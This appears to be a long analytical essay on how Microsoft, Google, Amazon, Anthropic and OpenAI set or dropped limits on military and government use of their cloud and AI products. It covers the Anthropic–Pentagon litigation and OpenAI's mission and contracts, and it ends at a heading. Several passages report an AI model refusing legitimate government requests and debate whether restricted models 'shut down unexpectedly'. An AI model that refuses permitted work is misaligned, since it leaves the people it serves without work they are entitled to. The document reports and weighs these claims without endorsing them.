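Microsoft continued to investigate its Israeli subsidiary. In May 2026 it announced that the subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, would leave at the end of the month. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) praises his record and mentions no dispute. Globes reported that he left after an inquiry into whether local managers had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Azure. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department had also left, and Microsoft France had taken over supervision. The National (2026) reported that No Azure for Apartheid accused the company of trying to cover up its actions. In August Microsoft appointed a new head, Nati Amsterdam, who had run Nvidia's Israeli business.

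Human rights were probably not the only concern at headquarters. The servers were in the Netherlands, so European privacy law might apply, and both Globes and IHRB treat this legal exposure as an important reason for the inquiry. Microsoft's principles and its legal interests favored the same course, so we can't tell from this case what the company would have done if they had conflicted.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, its final account, issued in June 2026, leaves the September findings unchanged. Microsoft promises closer checks before it signs national-security contracts, and repeat reviews when a project or the political situation changes. It will also review how it handles security clearances outside the United States. The company does not explain how clearances relate to the case, but an employee with a clearance may be forbidden to tell a manager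 abroad what a customer is doing.

The Decoder points out that the final account does not mention the departures and that nobody examined the military's data. EFF complains that Microsoft has never said exactly which services it suspended. That makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the remaining ones could support similar surveillance.

The dispute has moved to those services. In December 2026 two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft over Al Munasseq, the app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits to work, travel for medical care or visit family. Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that the groups rely on a whistleblower's records, which Amnesty's Security Lab reviewed, to argue that Microsoft's Dutch servers handle the app's security and authentication.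 A regulator can demand answers and, unlike a supplier, has not promised the customer privacy.

The ministry's contract with Microsoft comes up for renewal at the end of 2026. Globes reported in May that both sides wanted to continue on a smaller scale. It estimated that defence units had already moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as office software.

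### The Nimbus contract

Amazon and Google were the natural places to go because in 2021 they had won Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI (IsraelValley, *Project Nimbus*, 2026). Microsoft had bid and lost. The winners agreed to build data centres in Israel, which keeps the government's data further from foreign regulators. French and German laws require companies to check for human rights abuses in their supply chains, and in a 2022 legal opinion obtained by +972 Magazine, Israel's justice ministry expressed concern that courts could order suppliers to restrict their services to Israel.

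Israel also seems to have protected itself against restrictions by its suppliers. Its contract with Google and Amazon is secret, but according to Globes it is believed to make unilateral cancellation hard for the companies and to let the government collect data more freely than Microsoft's agreements do. The Guardian and its partners reported in October 2025 that the two companies are not allowed to suspend Israel's access even if it breaks their terms of service.

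Google has said that ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable-use policy, and that the work is not aimed at military uses relevant to weapons or intelligence. Both companies have denied evading any legal obligation. These statements are consistent with the reported clause, because a contract can forbid a customer to do something and also forbid the supplier to switch off the service when the customer does it. Under such a contract, Google could complain, and perhaps sue, but it could not switch off services as Microsoft did, even if the customer's use violated its published AI principles.

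A government has good reason to want such a clause. If its tax office and hospitals run on a foreign company's computers, it can't let that company shut them down over bad press. But the reported clause doesn't distinguish a hospital from an intelligence unit. Negotiators could write one that does, for example by guaranteeing civilian services and letting the supplier suspend the rest. A customer as large as a government may refuse to sign it, especially if a competitor will accept less power to suspend service.

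## Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon

The Nimbus contract reportedly let Google and Amazon keep their terms of use but not the power to suspend service. The American military wanted to remove such terms entirely. In late 2025 it asked Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, to accept an any-lawful-use clause, which lets a government customer use a model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, and in early 2026 the government declared the company a risk to national security.

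Anthropic said that dropping the two limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

### Two bans on paper

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

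Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its public one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. The surveillance ban did not protect foreigners, so it would not have covered an archive like Unit 8200's.

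Both bans existed only as contract terms. After delivering the model, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down, or see what the military typed into it. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but the company never received the scores. Microsoft could check its own billing records, while Anthropic depended almost entirely on officials and contractors being willing to honor the terms they had signed.

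The Pentagon had accepted this arrangement. While both bans were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Anthropic said it had heard only praise for Claude's performance.

### The demand and the deadline

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from 4 December until 4 March.

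The demand became general policy on 9 January 2026, when Pete Hegseth, who uses the title Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. Amodei argued for firm limits in an essay that month and in a newspaper interview in February.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which the government had used in 1967 to speed up deliveries of Agent Orange, to compel it to supply Claude without the bans. The two threats contradicted each other, because the designation would imply that Claude was too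 dangerous to use, while invoking the Act would imply that the military needed it.

On 26 February Amodei said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk and forbade any company doing business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

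The justification came afterwards. Michael's four-page risk memo is dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That same morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. (Press accounts vary on some of these dates. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), for instance, puts the removal order on 6 March.)

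### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress passed the first, now section 3252 of the military code, after worrying in 2010 that global supply chains exposed the Pentagon's computer systems to attack. The second, section 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company excluded under section 4713 must bring its challenge in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, with opposite results.

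| | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Actions reviewed | Section 3252 designation, Trump's order to agencies, Hegseth's order to contractors | Section 4713 designation |
| Was Claude a risk of the kind the law covers? | No | Yes |
| Why did officials act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a term they thought essential |
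| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | Yes |

Lin had suspended all three actions in March. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, mainly because she found that officials had punished it for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Her main evidence was a post in which Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and a memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin didn't believe this, because the bans had been in place for two years without trouble and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public.

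Lin also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system or "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She took this to mean covert tampering, not open bargaining over terms. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during fighting, but by the summer the government no longer disputed that the company had no access to a model after delivering it. The government still feared that a future version might contain something hidden. Lin replied that any supplier's opaque model carries the same risk, and that the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude and decides when to install it.

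The procedure was faulty as well. Hegseth should have told Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he discussed none in his letters. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with the company.

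Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy anything and left it free to end its contracts lawfully and choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start. In April it acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" but refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

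In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under the 2018 law. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority reasoned that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation. On speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company favoured regulating AI.

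Lin had considered what seem to be the same incidents and concluded much less from them. The refusals the government cited to her happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In a conversation with another contractor, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation. Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and the record contained no sign that anyone had tried to stop it.

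Because the statutes differ, both courts could be right about the law, but they can't both be right about why officials acted. Lin's account fits the timing better, since the memo came after the announcement and the friendly email came after the memo. But Anthropic had been arguing publicly for AI safety for years, and the Pentagon moved against it only after it rejected the clause. Lin gave this less weight, and it fits the majority's account.

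### The dissent and the petition for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had already criticised the designation at the hearing in May, according to Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog. The Clearinghouse summarises her dissent as an argument about how the 2018 law defines a supply chain risk. It reports her as saying that Anthropic "did fall" within the definition, but that would support the majority, so it is presumably a mistake for "did not". If so, she read the 2018 law much as Lin read the older one, as not covering an open disagreement over terms.

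On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree because it had reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those three cases are thin evidence because they leave out the petitions that the court turned down. The panel has delayed its decision from taking effect, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), but the delay does not in itself lift the designation, which the court had already declined to suspend.

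### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, and judges can enforce them, whereas nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier added its own bans, the limits on the armed forces would depend on which company won a contract and could change with its management. Terms like "mass surveillance" also need interpreting, and an officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company's lawyers to do it. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders suggested that the department call them to request an exception to a ban. Anthropic may have thought of this as flexibility, but it is understandable that a military official took it as a veto.

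NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use AI in either of the ways Anthropic ruled out. If so, the bans would have restricted it little. But an organisation may reasonably refuse to promise a supplier what it already intends, if it expects arguments about borderline cases or does not want the next supplier to ask for more.

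The second argument is that a restricted model might fail when soldiers need it. Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin's finding that Anthropic has no off switch does not rule this out, because a model trained to refuse some requests may also refuse a legitimate one that resembles them, as chatbots sometimes do with harmless questions. Testing beforehand will not cover every situation.

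However, this argument is about how Anthropic trains Claude, while the dispute was about what the contract allowed. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban. If it had signed the any-lawful-use clause on 27 February, the Claude already on military computers would have answered every prompt as before. The government told Lin that it feared tampering "regardless of" its contractual rights, and she inferred that Anthropic would have received the designation even if it had signed.

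Anthropic defends the weapons ban mainly on the grounds that Claude isn't reliable enough. Language models can act in ways their developers did not intend, and the risk grows when they work with little supervision. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from knowing how these particular models fail and were not "second-guessing" the military's expertise. Manufacturers commonly refuse to approve their products for uses in which they may fail. The military can answer that it tests the models itself and is a better judge of weapons. Anthropic's argument would also no longer apply to a model that was reliable enough.

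The surveillance ban rests more on civil rights. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". If he is right, a contract term allowing "any lawful use" gives people very little protection where they need it most. Singapore's promise about contact-tracing data had run into a similar problem with an older statute. As with model licences, the obvious reply is that Congress should change the law, which would be a better remedy. Until it does, a contract term may be the only limit, even though it covers only one company's model.

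Anthropic's third argument would hold even if the company were wrong about both uses. Its lawyer told the appeals court that a government unhappy with the model can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On this view, a supplier that declines a job is not exercising a veto, and a state that labels it a security threat for declining is punishing it. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026), a free-speech group, filed a brief supporting Anthropic with the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute. At the July hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, and the government's lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

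The Pentagon responds that if it did not buy from Anthropic, Claude would still be inside products that other contractors sell to the military. This is a real gap, since contractors had been building Claude into their products for some time. But Michael did not mention it in his memo, and Lin pointed to ordinary procurement rules that can exclude a subcontractor.

One can accept much of both cases. Elected officials can decide which lawful things the military does, and a company can decide which of those things it will sell its products for. The two positions conflict only when officials treat a refusal to sell as a threat in itself. Hegseth did so in his order to contractors, because it extended to business unrelated to the military. The narrower exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld is harder to judge, since an army does have to know that its tools will work.

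### What happened to Claude

Anthropic kept both bans, so its contracts still forbid using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous killing on the Pentagon's behalf. The restraint held to that extent because Anthropic refused to sign, not because it could detect or stop a breach. While the military was phasing out Claude, the bans depended on its good faith, even though it had just rejected them.

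Anthropic's refusal was expensive. In the weeks before Lin's first ruling, more than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the designation. One partner switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no part in the dispute. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. The government pointed out that the company's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because she had suspended the measures by then.

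The section 4713 designation still keeps Claude out of the military's systems and out of contractors' work for the military, even for the foreign-intelligence analysis and cyber operations that Anthropic was willing to support. But parts of the government continued to want the company's technology. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos in April, about a month after Hegseth's determination. Mythos is a newer Anthropic model that the company was offering for cyber defence.

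### What the military could buy instead

Hegseth had told Amodei, correctly, that he had plenty of other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and Google has since signed a classified contract. The military could also run Meta's open-weight Llama models on its own computers, because Meta had waived its ban on military use for American agencies. Anthropic's refusal therefore kept the military from using Claude for surveillance or weapons, but did little to determine whether it would use other AI for them.

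Anthropic was harder to replace than Joseph Redmon had been. Only a few companies make models as capable as Claude, and Michael still tried to reach a deal after calling Anthropic hostile, which suggests that the Pentagon did not regard those companies as interchangeable. If several of them had insisted on the same two bans, the Pentagon would have had to bargain or accept a weaker model. But each company could expect a competitor to take the contract if it insisted on the bans.

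### What other companies will ask for

Hegseth's January order applies to every purchase of AI services, so a company that wants to set its own limits now has to ask for an exception, knowing what happened to the last company that asked. Losing a contract would hurt an AI company less than having its other customers wonder whether they may still do business with it.

After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to give up Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A software firm that sells to the Pentagon may conclude that the safest model to build on is one whose maker sets no limits on its use. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain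 risk and leaves contractors more uncertain. CCIA had an interest in the outcome, since it had joined TechNet (2026), another industry group, in a brief supporting Anthropic.

Some employees of rivals OpenAI and Google were also alarmed, and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. In the San Francisco case, 38 people working in AI warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about dangerous uses. These predictions will be hard to check, because a company that quietly drops a limit before negotiations begin leaves no refusal, lawsuit or court record.

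In July a defence bill in Congress contained language that would stop the Pentagon from designating an American company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). Even if this became law, the Pentagon would not have to accept any company's limits, and Hegseth's order to put the any-lawful-use clause in every AI contract would stand.

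## OpenAI's founding mission

Anthropic cited its founding purpose when it refused the Pentagon's terms. On 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, OpenAI signed an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI defends its military work as serving its own founding mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

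### A charity with a charter

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. Its announcement (OpenAI, 2015) promised to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the founders as wanting AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". OpenAI has since removed the word "safely" from the announcement on its site, which still carries the 2015 date.

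OpenAI's mission is written into its nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which is harder to change than a web page. The certificate commits the nonprofit to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and excludes "the private gain of any person", according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which critics of OpenAI's later restructuring addressed to two state attorneys general. The directors have a duty to pursue that purpose. If they neglect it, the public usually cannot sue, but the state attorney general can act on the public's behalf. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the state's attorney general as the representative of OpenAI's beneficiaries, "all of humanity". The federal tax authority can also withdraw a charity's tax exemption.

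In its Charter, published in 2018 and still on its site, OpenAI promises to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power" and declares that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, but publishing a statement of principles does not create a duty that humanity could enforce in court. OpenAI also makes an unusually definite promise to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

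OpenAI published a newer set of principles in April 2026. A comparison by Index.vn found them vaguer than the earlier set, with fewer commitments by OpenAI and more suggestions for the whole industry.

### A cap on profits

Training large models soon cost more than donors would give. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

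The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in it, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even at the expense of their own stake. This gave the Charter some contractual force, mainly by making it harder for investors to complain that OpenAI had put safety ahead of profit. It did not give anyone a new right to object if they thought OpenAI had put profit ahead of safety.

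In November 2023 the board used its main power and fired Altman, who was by then chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, had accused him in a memo of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). The directors did not need a court's permission or the investors' consent. But most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman got his job back within days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to remove him, lost their seats.

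OpenAI's board could dismiss Altman, but it could not make employees work for his successor, and the company would have been little use to the mission without its researchers. The directors acted because of concerns about Altman's honesty, not a particular product or customer, so the episode is an imperfect test of the mission. It does show that a legal right of control gives a board little power when employees can leave together.

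### The two attorneys general

In late 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it restructured (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). It planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' returns. The first version of the plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

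*Not For Private Gain* argued that the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit would breach their duty to the public if the nonprofit gave up control of the company. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the group of "serious misconceptions". But under pressure from Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge.

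The restructuring went ahead in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the company, Microsoft 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. Gioino writes that the Foundation gave up 74 percent of control, but that figure describes ownership. The Foundation holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them too. The attorneys general agreed not to object on these main conditions:

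- The company's mission must be identical to the nonprofit's, and the nonprofit must approve any change to it.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' money.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must have no seat on the company's board.
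- OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's mission or control, or to a move of either headquarters out of the state.

OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) lasts until both sides agree to end it, and the San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes over it. It restrains OpenAI much more firmly than the Charter does, because someone outside OpenAI can now enforce it.

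The arrangement still has gaps. The attorney general must be notified of a change but cannot veto it, and would have to go to court to stop it. Most of the safeguards depend on special shares that the nonprofit's board may give up. All but the two independent members of that board may also sit on the company's board, though they receive yearly training on their duty to the mission. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nearest thing to an exception is the 2023 firing, which was reversed in less than a week.

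An attorney general also has to consider the state's interests. Bonta's memorandum records OpenAI's jobs and tax payments in California and binds the company to keep its headquarters there, though the location presumably doesn't matter to humanity as a whole. The conditions concern who runs the company and how safe its models are, and none of them mentions military customers.

### The mission on the tax return

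American charities describe their mission on their annual tax returns, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. Willison (2026) extracted the mission descriptions from each of OpenAI's returns in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*.

| Tax year | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | First version: benefit humanity "as a whole", free of any need for financial return; help the world build safe AI; share plans openly |
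| 2018 | Openness goes |
| 2020 | "As a whole" goes |
| 2021 | OpenAI will itself build general-purpose AI and deploy it responsibly |
| 2022 | The AI will "safely" benefit humanity |
| 2024 | One sentence remains: ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity |

Gioino reports that "safely" was in every filing before the last, but in the texts she prints, the word appears only in 2022 and 2023. The earlier ones have "safe AI technology" instead. The last version does not mention safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who drew attention to the deletion, thinks it will now be hard to hold either board accountable for safety. Before he raised this concern, OpenAI had said in announcing the restructuring that its words had changed "to serve the same goal". The remaining sentence matches the mission in its 2018 Charter.

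The attorneys general partly answered Ebrahim's worry with terms that make directors put the mission first in decisions on safety. The loss of the other phrase, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", may matter more. A court could have examined whether that was true of OpenAI, and after 2019 the answer would have been awkward. It is much harder to say what evidence would prove that a company was failing to benefit all of humanity.

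### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and left the board in 2018, tried to enforce the mission in court. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, in federal court in California. His main claim was breach of charitable trust. Someone who receives money for a stated charitable purpose may have to use it for that purpose. Musk argued that the defendants had turned a charity into a business and enriched themselves, and he accused Microsoft of helping them.

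Musk would have had to prove first that his dealings with Altman and Brockman had created a trust, and then that they had broken it. Altman and OpenAI said that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had known this. They also said he had wanted control of the company and sued only after starting a competitor, xAI.

The case depended on whether Musk had sued in time. A claim for breach of charitable trust had to be brought within three years, so he could not sue over a breach he had known about before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that its for-profit arm was created in 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023 led OpenAI to remove its profit caps.

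On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they did not get past the first question on the verdict form. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. OpenAI's lawyer told reporters the jury had found that OpenAI was "a not-for-profit, mission-driven organization". The jury made no such finding, because it never considered whether anyone had breached the mission. The attorneys general did not decide that either when they agreed not to object to the restructuring.

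Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder, 2026). It is unclear whether he has done so. Gonzalez Rogers suggested he would struggle on appeal because when the time limit for suing began is a question of fact, and she saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

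The deadline for suing matters to anyone hoping to hold an organisation to its purpose. OpenAI changed in steps, from a charity alone to a charity with a capped-profit company, and then to a charity with a company whose profits are uncapped. A donor who sues at the first step may have little harm to show, but by the last step the deadline may have passed. Koops noticed a similar problem with function creep, where no single step seems worth objecting to.

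### From a ban to a contract

None of these disputes concerned how customers used OpenAI's models, which its usage policy governs. Until 10 January 2024, the policy banned activities with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. OpenAI then rewrote it without announcing the change. The new version still banned using the service to harm others or to develop or use weapons, but it no longer mentioned "military and warfare", as The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

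OpenAI said it wanted a clearer document and that some national-security work fitted its mission, such as the tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to secure open-source software. A spokesperson told Army Technology that it had been unclear whether the old ban allowed this work. That is a fair reason to make an exception for cyber defence, but it does not explain why OpenAI removed the whole ban. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that a ban on weapons alone would leave OpenAI free to support the command systems around them, and that weapons could not honestly be separated from those systems.

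OpenAI's ban on military use had been a weak restraint even before the company removed it. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and Microsoft, a large defence contractor, was reselling OpenAI's software. OpenAI could drop the ban without anyone's consent, just as Meta could later waive the military ban in Llama's licence.

In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, but committed just under $2 million at the start, according to Breaking Defense (2025). OpenAI (2025) gave examples of uses such as health care for soldiers' families, procurement data and cyber defence, and said every use had to follow its policies. The Pentagon's description covered "both warfighting and enterprise domains", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI bags $200M Pentagon contract to explore defense industry AI applications* (2025). Google, xAI and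 Anthropic signed similar contracts that summer. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on documents the site obtained by suing the government, shows that all four companies agreed to help refine their models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

### The agreement for classified systems

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language it quotes is looser, allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Nor may it be used for unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information, "as consistent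 with" existing legal authorities. These limits mostly repeat rules that already bind the military. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stand today, so a later relaxation would not apply. That would be a real restriction, but the published clause gives a version date only for the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons.

After an outcry, Altman negotiated additions to the agreement, and OpenAI published them on 2 March. They forbid intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. This ban is the part of the agreement most likely to exclude something the government considers legal. The Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval, although Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national-security work, had claimed that the Pentagon had no authority to analyse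 purchased data at scale.

Critics told The Intercept that words such as "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a loophole, because agencies that spy on foreigners routinely also collect Americans' data and call it incidental. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that officials would count building dossiers from government and commercial databases as "surveillance". Carson's political group receives money from Anthropic, and The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the objection rests on published wording that anyone can check.

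OpenAI's technical safeguards look stronger than its contract. The models run only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI controls, and engineers with security clearances work alongside the military. OpenAI says this lets it verify that nobody crosses its red lines, and that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. Anthropic had stricter contract terms but could not see any prompts. If OpenAI's system works as described, the company can detect a breach and cut off access, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200.

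Outsiders cannot tell whether it does. The amended contract has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it before releasing the document. Another clause allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings" to help the military use the system, which may make them reluctant to inspect that use. Altman reportedly told staff that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the technology.

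The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version of OpenAI's Pentagon contract that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was a draft and that OpenAI rejected the phrase. If so, OpenAI held to a limit in negotiation. But the government has redacted the matching section of the later agreement, so only the two parties know what replaced the phrase.

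By July 2026 OpenAI had also published general rules, *OpenAI Principles for National Security Partnerships*, which do not rule out intelligence work, offensive operations or help with choosing targets. OpenAI refuses to support systems that select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization", but the rules do not require a person to approve each action. People can instead decide beforehand what kind of target a system may attack, where and for how long. The rules might therefore allow a weapon that picks its own targets within those limits, although OpenAI's red line in February was that its technology would not direct autonomous weapons at all.

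In 2023, OpenAI's usage policy banned military use of its models, but OpenAI now permits it case by case. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar customers from using the models for national security "without our review and approval". They also let OpenAI exempt chosen partners from some of its other bans.

### Does scale serve the mission?

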